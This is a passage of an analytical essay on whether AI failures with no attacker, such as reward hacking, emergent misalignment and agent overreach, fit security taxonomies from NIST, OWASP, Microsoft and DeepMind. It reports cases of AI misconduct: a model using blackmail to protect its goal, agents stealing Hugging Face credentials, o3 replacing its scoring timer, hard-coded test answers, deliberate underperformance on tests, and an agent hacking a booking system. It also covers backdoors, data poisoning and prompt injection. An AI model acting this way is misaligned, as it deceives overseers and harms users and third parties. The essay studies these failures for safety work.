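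The trained model is a better candidate for the attacker when it acts as an agent. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines tests in which a model must either do harm or accept the loss of a goal, and cites a case where a model resorted to blackmail to protect a goal that its instructions had given it. In a sense, that model had a goal opposed to the defender's, though the experimenters had supplied it. A model that has only stopped refusing harmful requests has no such goal. It complies with whoever asks, and if somebody asks for help with a crime, that person is the attacker. The model also has no move in the Berkeley game, because the classifier f doesn't exist until the defender's procedure has run, and then it only labels inputs.

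Developers can be attackers in the full sense. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer could hide a backdoor that works only for people with a secret key. For the customer, this is an ordinary threat from an attacker with unusually good access. A careless developer has the same access but no motive to attack. Treating that developer as the attacker also makes the threat model nearly useless, because the developer controls all of the training data, and Barreno and colleagues find it hard to see how a learner can learn anything useful when an attacker has that control.

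The remaining option is to say that nobody is the attacker, which makes the game a decision under uncertainty with one player. I expect this to describe both fine-tuning failures best, and it doesn't require inventing an attacker. But it misses something important about reward hacking. Random faults that start rare stay rare, whereas reinforcement learning amplifies faults that earn reward. In the toy model, a cheat that began at 1% of attempts took about 15 updates to reach half. One that began at 0.01% would take about 31, so making the cheat a hundred times rarer only doubles the delay, assuming the model still tries it now and then. Even if nobody is attacking, developers shouldn't treat a loophole as an accident with a fixed probability.

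### One dataset, two authors

The influence axis seemed to survive without an attacker, but it's worth asking what the label "causative attack" then describes. Suppose a saboteur writes a fine-tuning set that quietly weakens a model's refusals. In another company, a careless engineer happens to write exactly the same set for an innocent purpose. Both train the same starting model on it:

final weights = Train(starting weights, data, random seed)

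The saboteur's model and the engineer's are identical if both are trained on the same data with the same seed and the same deterministic software, because the motive behind the data isn't an input to training. The term "causative attack" applies only to the saboteur's model, so it must describe the data's history rather than the model's state.

This is consistent with the educational control for emergent misalignment, in which a legitimate reason for insecure code prevented the effect. That reason was written into the prompts, so the training data was different. A private reason that isn't in the data can't prevent the effect.

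Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, starting from deliberate attacks. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in an image classifier's training set. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the classifier towards "cat". They also found that a tennis ball already worked in much the same way, though nobody had altered the data to make it do so. They argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, no defence can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

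The history still matters for predicting what happens next. Suppose that a screening tool catches 95% of harmful datasets. An engineer who makes one mistake has a 5% chance of getting it through. A saboteur who submits 20 variants has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and a better one if each rejection reveals something about the tool. Barreno and colleagues call attempts to learn about a classifier by querying it probing attacks. An engineer may repeat a mistake out of habit, but has no reason to keep varying it until it passes.

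Whether there was an attacker also matters for the response. The company with the saboteur should revoke that person's access, check whatever else they touched, and perhaps keep quiet about how the screening works. At the other company, the engineer needs to know exactly what the tool found, so that the failure doesn't happen again. The model needs the same repair in both companies.

The thought experiment has a limit, because data can contain evidence of how it was produced. An innocent person could easily assemble a set of everyday instructions, but it's much harder to imagine someone accidentally producing a backdoor that responds only to a secret key. Even then, the paper on undetectable backdoors shows that the resulting model can look exactly like an ordinary one, so the evidence might never be found.

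### Searching inputs and searching policies

The resemblance between reward hacking and an attack is strongest in the mathematics, since both involve searching for the weak points of a fixed and imperfect judge. In the simplest exploratory attack, the attacker searches over inputs:

x* = the x in A that maximises C(x, f(x), y)

A is the set of inputs the attacker can produce, f is the finished classifier, y is the true label and C is the defender's cost. Training searches over policies:

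π* = the π in Π that maximises J₂(π)

Π is the set of policies that training can reach, and J₂ is the expected proxy reward. If each policy only submitted one fixed answer, J₂ would be the grader's score for that answer, and searching over policies would be the same as searching over inputs to the grader. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) accordingly lists a reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one source of reward gaming, but notes that the agent can't necessarily feed the reward model any input it likes and has to bring that input about in its environment.

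A more basic difference is that the attacker's formula includes the defender's true cost, which the attacker wants to raise, while the training formula leaves out the true reward, J₁. A hypothetical choice between four programs shows why this matters.

| Program | Grader's score | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected answers, hard-coded | 1.0 | 0 |
| Working program with a hidden backdoor | 0.7 | −10 |
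| Empty file | 0 | 0 |

Suppose any program scoring at least 0.5 is accepted. An attacker who wants to hurt the user submits the backdoor, while training settles on the hard-coded answers. If the developers fix the grader so that hard-coded answers score zero, training moves to the honest solution, but the attacker still submits the backdoor. Real graders have more than one loophole, so the repair is rarely this easy. Still, closing loopholes brings training closer to what the developers want, though it doesn't change an attacker's aims.

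Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The definition doesn't require anyone or anything to search for such a pair. It is also symmetrical, so the two functions are still hackable if the proxy and the true reward are swapped, whereas an attack has a victim and can't be reversed this way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to two models of how the world responds to actions, with the reward held fixed. A plan can then look good in an inaccurate simulator and do badly in reality, even though the reward is right and nobody interfered.

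*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes adversarial over-optimisation from the accidental kind. In the adversarial kind, an opponent has a model of the victim and uses it to select cases where the victim's own model performs badly. If the victim relies on a noisy measurement, for example, the opponent can steer it towards the cases with the most noise. Accidental steering, as Manheim calls it, happens when several agents together push a system past the point where their measures stop tracking their goals. Suppose that point is 10 and four agents each add 3. Together they pass it, though none would have done so alone and none expected the others to act. Manheim gives the real example of two simple pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of an unremarkable biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

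A plain reward hack is neither of these, because it needs only one optimiser and a faulty measure. Training can find the loophole even if the system has no model of the developers. OpenAI's agents were closer to Manheim's opponent, because they reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them, though they got it wrong.

### Did it mean to?

The Berkeley definition of an attacker also requires purpose. Lawyers have had to define purpose for people, and *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) borrows the legal philosopher Duff's account. On this account, a person acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The paper suggests that reward could stand in for wanting, but that applying "belief" to such simple agents may stretch the word too far.

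Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to avoid looking inside the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good:

value of the chosen action ≤ value of another action, with the outcome guaranteed

Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. (Ward and colleagues note that the law also has a notion of indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain.)

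An observer can test for intent by guaranteeing an outcome and watching whether the behaviour changes. The CoinRun agent ran on to the end of the level even when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so by this test it hadn't intended to get the coin. GPT-4, told to make a user say "banana", stopped hinting once the user had said the word, which counts as intent under the same test.

The intention test gives a mixed answer for a reward hack. If the program were certain to pass its tests anyway, the model would presumably have no reason to hard-code the answers, so it intends to pass. If the program were certain to be useless anyway, the model would act the same way, so it does not intend that result, as in the example of Alice's car. In the Hugging Face case, the break-in counts as intended because it was a step towards information about the scorer, and Ward and colleagues count the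 necessary steps towards a goal as intended. By this definition, "attacker" suits most of those agents better than it suits the coding model, though nobody has run the experiment on either.

The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. According to the test, GPT-4 had therefore intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have helped the model detect what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Their proof that behaviour reveals intention requires an agent that responds optimally to every change, and it's unclear how close a language model comes to that. The behavioural definition is also very broad. A thermostat would seem to meet it, because it stops heating a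 room that the sun has already warmed.

The question may have no single right answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which combination a system has. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares an agent's probability of reaching an outcome with the highest probability it could have achieved. If the two are close, the paper concludes only that the agent "shows evidence of intending something".

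In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object to much of the evidence for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare research on scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, where enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. In one widely cited experiment, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did so, which is also what one would expect of a model that follows instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster on stage is weak evidence of how he behaves at home.

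I think the criticism about instructions is right for many of those experiments, but it doesn't explain the July break-in, where the agents had clear instructions to stay within their task. The comparison to an actor is harder to dismiss, but it matters less to a company whose credentials were taken, because the company has to replace them whether the agents were sincere or playing a role.

When choosing a defence, it is probably more useful to ask whether a system adapts than whether it acts with intent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. When OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, they found others. The models that Guo and colleagues had damaged with harmless data did not adapt in this way, and a handful of safety examples repaired them.

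## How have security bodies made room for failures without an attacker?

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt by Microsoft and Harvard to list both attacks and failures without an attacker in one document. It identifies 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and 6 unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". It also notes whether each attack breaks the usual rules about who may access what.

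| | Failures listed |
|---|---|
| **Intentional, within normal access** | Perturbed inputs; poisoned training data; model inversion (recovering private features); membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data); model stealing; reprogramming a model for another task; physical objects made to fool a model |
| **Intentional, breaking access rules** | A provider recovering a customer's training data; tampering with the supply chain; backdoors; exploiting ordinary software bugs |
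| **Unintentional** | Reward hacking; side effects; distributional shifts; natural adversarial examples; common corruptions; incomplete testing |

For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three properties that computer security traditionally protects. In their definitions, confidentiality means that only authorised parties can see the system's components, integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can get access to it. For all six unintentional failures, they list only "Safety of the system".

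The two lists include similar failures. If an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image, the paper calls it a perturbation attack and counts it against integrity, even though the attacker changes only the image, not the system. If the noise has an innocent cause, the paper calls it a common corruption and counts it against safety. The model may make the same mistake in both cases, so the two entries differ only in the intent behind the noise.

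As a result of this work, Microsoft changed its development process and gave machine-learning engineers a threat model to use before deployment. The paper describes no similar step for the list of unintentional failures. That list also predates many of the failures that concern developers now. It defines reward hacking and side effects only for reinforcement learning, and a chat model that stops refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data would fit only under incomplete testing, if anywhere.

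### A taxonomy of attacks only

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a narrower approach in its 2025 taxonomy. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that design flaws can cause failures without an attacker, but they place such failures outside the taxonomy's scope. They sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the attacker's goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse by getting round the system owner's restrictions.

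The "Misaligned Outputs" entry in NIST's taxonomy also involves an attacker, despite its name. It covers attackers who hide instructions in web pages or documents that a model reads, so that the model's output serves their aims. In alignment research, by contrast, misalignment comes from what the model has learned.

This boundary is also hard to maintain on technical grounds. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an undesired behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. A jailbreak can therefore exploit a bad tendency left over from training. The taxonomy covers the jailbreak but not how the tendency got there. Vassilev and colleagues say that work to relate adversarial machine learning more precisely to AI safety is ongoing.

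### Excessive agency and rogue agents

Other security lists start from what an AI system can do. OWASP, a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software security risks, included "excessive agency" in its 2025 list for language-model applications. An application has this weakness when it gives a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job requires. The category applies whether the damage starts with an attacker's hidden instruction or with the model's own mistake. Google's Secure AI Framework has a similar category, "rogue actions", for unintended actions by an agent, whether accidental or malicious. MITRE ATLAS, by contrast, catalogues the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, so an agent that misbehaves without an attacker's involvement does not fit naturally into it.

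The excessive agency category includes failures without an attacker because it applies whatever the cause. It works well for an agent that deletes files it never needed to touch, but it doesn't help much with a coding model that writes code that just returns the expected test answers, because doing so takes only the permission to write code, which the model needs for its job.

OWASP (2025) released a separate top ten list of risks for agents in December 2025. The first three categories are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse, which OWASP illustrates with incidents such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data. The tenth category, "rogue agents", seems the most natural place for failures without an attacker, but security companies describe it differently. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes rogue agents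 as "compromised or malicious" agents that may collude, copy themselves or hijack workflows. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes them as agents that drift into harmful behaviour while pursuing an optimisation goal. A company relying on Palo Alto's description would probably start by looking for whoever had compromised its agent, while one relying on Straiker's would also consider that there might be no attacker.

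### NIST's category for uncompromised models

On 8 January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets out three kinds of risk that come from using machine-learning models inside agents:

- adversarial attacks during training or use, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads);
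- models with intentionally placed backdoors;
- uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example through specification gaming or the pursuit of misaligned objectives.

NIST's entry on uncompromised models identifies a security problem by its effect on data and systems, whatever the cause, and doesn't mention an attacker. When a careless engineer happens to write the same harmful dataset as a saboteur, NIST would put the saboteur's model under data poisoning and the engineer's under uncompromised models, but it would treat both as security risks if the models ran agents.

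Two conditions narrow the category. NIST limits the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes chatbots that don't act autonomously. The behaviour must also threaten one of the three properties. Only some of the failures from earlier sections meet both conditions.

| Failure | Can the system act on others? | Property harmed | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take Hugging Face's credentials | Yes | Confidentiality | Yes |
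| o3 replaces the timer that scores its work | Yes | Integrity of the test result | Yes |
| A coding agent returns expected answers instead of solving the problem | Yes | None clearly | Doubtful |
| A chat model stops refusing harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning | No | None clearly | No |
| A chat model gives malicious advice after training on insecure code | No | None clearly | No |

The break-in at Hugging Face, six months after the request, fits the category almost perfectly. The coding agent, however, is a clear case of specification gaming, which is NIST's own example. The agent had permission to write the program, it leaked nothing, and every system stayed up, but the user got a program that doesn't work.

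NIST also did little to invite answers about failures without an attacker. None of its questions mentions misalignment or specification gaming, and its only example of a model-level control is robustness to prompt injection.

### When the agent has permission

Anthropic (2026) gave three examples in its reply. It develops the Claude models, so it has a commercial interest in how NIST defines their failures. In the first example, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The agent deletes everything in either group, but the user meant only the emails in both. The agent's reading is arguably the more literal one. Another agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A third agent can't use the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters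 and public information.

Anthropic argues that NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't cover any of the three. The definition covers events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority", and these agents arguably had authority for everything they did. Anthropic adds that the harms are often actions in the world rather than changes to data. It finds the same gap in several other NIST documents. A footnote in the guidelines on misuse, for instance, excludes accidental harm to public safety. The first draft of NIST's profile for generative AI, from April 2024, named misalignment and wrongly specified goals as a risk, but the final version three months later didn't.

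The argument about authority is more convincing than the argument about the three properties. When an agent deletes the wrong emails, the user loses access to data, which looks like an ordinary failure of availability. The salary case is also debatable. Anthropic says there was no technical breach of confidentiality, because the agent was allowed to read every document. But Siva Kumar and colleagues count membership inference as a breach of confidentiality, even though the attacker only sends ordinary queries and breaks no access rule. By that standard, confidentiality can be breached even when all the reading was permitted. The calendar case is the hardest to classify, since the message may have been harmless.

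In all three examples, the trouble lies between what the agent may do and what its user wants. If P is the set of actions that the agent's permissions allow, and I is the set that the user would approve of, then the failures are in

P − I

that is, the actions in P that are not in I. Access control can keep an agent inside P, and an administrator can make P smaller. But I depends on context that the agent often can't see, and Anthropic points out that finding paths the user didn't spell out is also what makes an agent useful. It therefore asks NIST for a shared vocabulary to describe such failures, and doesn't expect any definition to separate resourceful actions from unwanted ones in advance.

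Mallah (2026) describes a more worrying possibility in *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. In what he calls the synthetic insider threat, an agent with legitimate access could pursue a misaligned objective through a series of permitted steps, collecting data and credentials without setting off an alarm. Mallah recommends treating this gradual collection as a warning sign. He also wants evaluators to observe agents covertly over long periods, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better while it lasts. OpenAI's agents in July were easier to classify, since they used stolen credentials on systems they had no permission to access.

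### Does inconsistency belong there too?

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), signed by five researchers, proposes that NIST's category for uncompromised models should include plain unreliability, even when a model has no wrong objective. Its evidence comes from over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran each task five times and used twelve metrics in four groups, which they drew from safety engineering.

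| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | Does the agent behave the same way under the same conditions? | Outcomes, actions and their order, computing costs |
| **Robustness** | Does it cope when conditions change? | Effects of technical faults, altered data formats and reworded requests |
| **Predictability** | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | How well its stated confidence matches and separates successes and failures |
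| **Safety** | How bad are its failures? | Broken constraints and the severity of the harm |

The same agent often got different results on the same task from one run to the next. Agents often handled genuine faults well, such as a service timing out, but could still fail when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, which the researchers attribute to their having more ways to approach a task. Safety and calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, did improve, which the researchers take as a sign that developers can train for reliability when they try. Models released in 2026 may perform differently.

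A success rate can hide the kind of inconsistency they describe. Suppose that two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails on the same fifth of the tasks, so any two runs give the same results. The other has an 80% chance on every task each time, so the chance that two runs agree on a given task is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A company can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, but the second may fail anywhere.

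This becomes a security matter most clearly when the agent enforces a rule. The Princeton researchers give the example of an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. If the airline's policy is to refuse, and each attempt has a 60% chance of success, a customer who asks three times will get the refund with probability

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

The customer needs no technical skill, and may not even know that the first refusal was correct.

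The undeserved refund in this example costs the airline money, but it isn't obviously a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If it counts as a security failure because the agent applied a policy badly, then almost any mistake by an agent with responsibilities would count. Deleting a production database, which the researchers also mention, fits NIST's category much better. NIST's wording allows for this kind of failure because it gives specification gaming only as an example.

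Measuring reliability also wouldn't necessarily expose specification gaming. A coding agent that cheated by returning the tests' expected answers on every run would look perfectly consistent. If it had learned that this always passed the tests, its confidence would look well calibrated too. The safety metrics might catch the cheating, but only if someone had written a constraint against it.

### Extending the old frameworks

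Most of the other replies stayed closer to conventional security. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 of them for the Technology Policy Institute in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Commenters most often wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than create a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several industry groups wanted NIST to add material on agents to documents such as its AI risk management framework and its catalogue of security controls. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network called for shared resources, including an extension of MITRE ATLAS. Commenters generally ranked indirect prompt injection, which involves an attacker, as the top threat. The Princeton researchers had predicted that most replies would concentrate on attacks and backdoors.

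*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-5) reports that commenters widely agreed that AI agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

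Extending old frameworks may help more with failures that have no attacker than the focus on prompt injection suggests. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, commenters most often recommended least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), isolation, and controls that operate while the agent runs. All of these limit the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause, so a company that installs them against hijackers also gets some protection from an agent that games its task.

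Several commenters wanted at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. Mallah argues for putting such rules first because a control that doesn't reason can't be deceived. Such a control can still have holes, as OpenAI found when its agents got out in July.

The old frameworks are harder to extend where they rest on assumptions that don't hold for agents. Mallah identifies three gaps. The frameworks assume a fixed attack surface and predictable outputs, whereas an agent can react to anything it reads. They don't specify whose authority prevails when an agent's user, its developer and the platform want different things. They also don't cover harm that arises when many agents interact. His example of the last gap is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where he says agents created a religion, hired humans and produced malware, although no agent's designer had intended any of it.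 Inspecting the agents one at a time could miss the problem, because each might be behaving acceptably. NIST's category covers the behaviour of uncompromised models, but it's unclear whether that includes harm that can't be traced to any one model.

### Harms that touch none of the three properties

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam think a published NIST standard is likely to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases and to be used in government purchasing and insurance. A company could then meet the standard while running a model that does serious harm of a kind its definitions omit.

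One example is Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant, which usually justified loan decisions by sex, religion or similar traits when prompts invited it to. No data leaked, nobody altered a record without permission, and the assistant stayed available. A security team that checked only confidentiality, integrity and availability would find nothing wrong.

Mallah's reply also gives the example of models that deliberately do badly on tests of their capabilities. Such a model discloses and damages nothing unless it tampers with the test. But its developers may underestimate its capabilities and so release it with too few precautions. If the model later causes a breach, NIST's category would cover it, but by then the chance to prevent it during testing would have passed.

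Broadening the idea of integrity could cover these cases. Vassilev and colleagues describe an integrity violation in generative AI as an attacker forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives". Without the attacker, this is close to a definition of misalignment, and it would cover the credit-risk assistant, the models that underperform on purpose and the coding agent's useless program. But like the Berkeley idea of integrity, it would also cover ordinary mistakes. Siva Kumar and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by putting unintentional failures under a separate heading, "Safety of the system". That heading can include any harm a model might do, but an engineer can't learn from it what was damaged or where to start looking for the cause.

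## Does sorting risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural causes work better?

We can also classify AI failures by where they came from rather than by what they damage. By 2019 they were usually sorted into misuse, as when a campaigner fakes a video, and accidents, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories tend to focus on the last step before the harm.

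Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

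Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural cause of risk. Changing a malicious person's motives or access could prevent misuse, and a more careful or competent engineer could prevent an accident. When the cause is structural, changing one person or company leaves the risk about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

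An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that five companies are racing to release models, and that each release has a 10% chance of a serious fault if the company rushes its tests and a 2% chance if it doesn't. The chance of at least one serious fault is

all five rush: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

one tests fully: 1 − 0.98 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 36%

all five test fully: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

One careful company lowers the total only slightly, and may lose customers to the other four.

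AI can also change the structure itself. If it made missile submarines easier to track, a state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if nobody had misused an AI system and no system had malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accident. The Uber crash, for example, was both an accident and a product of the structure around it.

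### DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It makes structural risk a category of its own and divides accidents in two, according to whether the system knew it was causing harm.

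| Area | Definition | Main driver | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | The user "intentionally instructs the AI system to take actions that cause harm", which the developer did not intend | The user is an adversary | Keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors, through refusal training, monitoring, restricted access and protection of the model's weights |
| **Misalignment** | The system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer" | The AI is an adversary | Train the model under better oversight, then monitor and restrict it in case training failed |
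| **Mistakes** | The system "produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", not knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend | The real world is complex | Make systems more capable, avoid extreme stakes, check actions before they take effect, release in stages |
| **Structural risks** | Harms from "multi-agent dynamics" that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented | Incentives and culture | Build new norms and institutions |

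The four areas differ in who, if anyone, knowingly causes the harm. If the user does, it is misuse, and if the AI system does, it is misalignment. If nobody does, the harm is a mistake when it follows directly from a few outputs, and structural when it builds up among many actors. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and they think a developer can do much less about structural risks.

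Two of the four areas, misuse and misalignment, still involve an adversary, and in misalignment the adversary is the model itself. DeepMind therefore borrows an idea from computer security and plans to treat the model as an untrusted insider if training fails to align it.

Shah and colleagues give "knowingly" a broad technical meaning that doesn't require a theory of the model's mind. A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that its designers wouldn't endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it has to be present in the system or its training process. For example, a model that rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity may be unable to explain this, but the reason would still be intrinsic if researchers could train a probe (a simple classifier) to read ethnicity from the model's internal activity. An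 extrinsic reason depends on facts that the system never received. A joke about death might be in poor taste only because the user is at a funeral, which nobody told the model.

With this definition, most of the failures that fitted poorly into the attack classifications are easy to place. Misalignment covers a model that hard-codes test answers, one that gives malicious advice after training on insecure code, and Seth and colleagues' biased credit-risk assistant. Lost refusals are harder to place. The harm usually comes when a user asks for something dangerous, which is misuse, but the weakness comes from the developer's own fine-tuning. The developer would need to repair the model and keep monitoring its users.

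The definition of misalignment also fits the proposed defence, which Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. Overseers would know everything the system knew when it produced an output, and would always judge correctly whether to endorse it. This would rule out misalignment, because the reasons for misalignment lie in the model and its training. It wouldn't rule out a mistake caused by something the model couldn't have known. Shah and colleagues say they don't know whether informed oversight will work in practice.

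### Other ways to divide the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include reliability problems and loss of control, which roughly correspond to DeepMind's "mistakes" and "misalignment" categories.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they have kept updating. They sort causes separately by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Of the risks they could classify, the frameworks attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional causes accounted for 35% each. 13% of the risks arose before deployment and 62% after it.

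A classification can describe a developer's error directly if it records separately who or what caused a risk, whether it was intentional and when it arose. A bad reward function, for example, is a human, unintentional cause that arises before deployment. DeepMind's scheme includes this error only as a source of misalignment. MIT also has a second taxonomy, which sorts risks by kind of harm.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, start from accountability. They consider only harm to society at large, and sort it by asking up to five questions in order:

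1. Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact? If not, it is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is willful indifference.
5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is criminal weaponisation, and if so, state weaponisation.

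Every societal harm from AI has a place in this tree. Critch and Russell point out that this doesn't make the tree useful, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case. Their tree does draw attention to harm that no single creator is responsible for. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes.

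They put learned misbehaviour under "worse than expected". In one of their stories, an email assistant suggests replies, explains them, and learns from positive feedback whenever the user sends one. Users accept more suggestions when the assistant makes them nervous about giving offence, so it learns to do that, and over the years people become more distrustful of one another. The company didn't design this behaviour, but if it discovered the pattern and kept selling the product because it was profitable, the harm would count as willful indifference. The discovery wouldn't change the model, but it would probably matter a great deal to a regulator.

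### Four hard cases

The table applies three of these schemes to four awkward cases. The entries for Critch and Russell's scheme assume that the behaviour in each case is common enough to harm society.

| Case | DeepMind's areas | MIT's causes | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody poisons the training data, and the model turns malicious | Misalignment, possibly misuse too | Human, intentional, before deployment | Worse than expected, if the poisoner isn't one of the creators |
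| A user asks for cinema tickets, and the agent hacks the booking system | Misalignment | AI, intentional, after deployment | Worse than expected |
| An agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes a database | Mistake | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Worse than expected |
| Competition shortens testing, and a faulty model does harm | Structural, or the area of the particular fault | Human, intent debatable, before deployment | Diffusion of responsibility, worse than expected, or willful indifference |

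Shah and colleagues count faulty training data as an intrinsic reason for harm, whoever made it faulty, so a model trained on poisoned data is misaligned under their definition. Their idea of misuse includes a user who modifies a system to cause harm, so it may also cover the poisoner. A developer who treats the case only as misalignment might repair the model and leave the poisoner's access in place, while one who treats it only as misuse might lock out the poisoner and keep the damaged model.

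*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to take seats that other people already occupy. The choice of category affects the defence most in this case. Screening users for bad intentions wouldn't help, because the request is harmless. Treating the case as a mistake could make matters worse, since one of DeepMind's main remedies for mistakes is a more capable system, and a more capable agent might be a better hacker. The misalignment defences make more sense, because oversight during training could discourage such shortcuts and a monitor could stop the agent before it breaks in.

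If an agent deletes a database without having been told that it was in use, the reason for the harm is extrinsic and the deletion is a mistake. If the agent had read a message saying the database was in use, and a probe showed that its internal activity still reflected this fact during the deletion, the reason would look intrinsic. That would make the deletion misalignment, even though most people would still call it a misunderstanding. Better information would help in the first case and better training in the second. A check that blocks permanent deletions until a person approves them would work in both, so the label matters less here.

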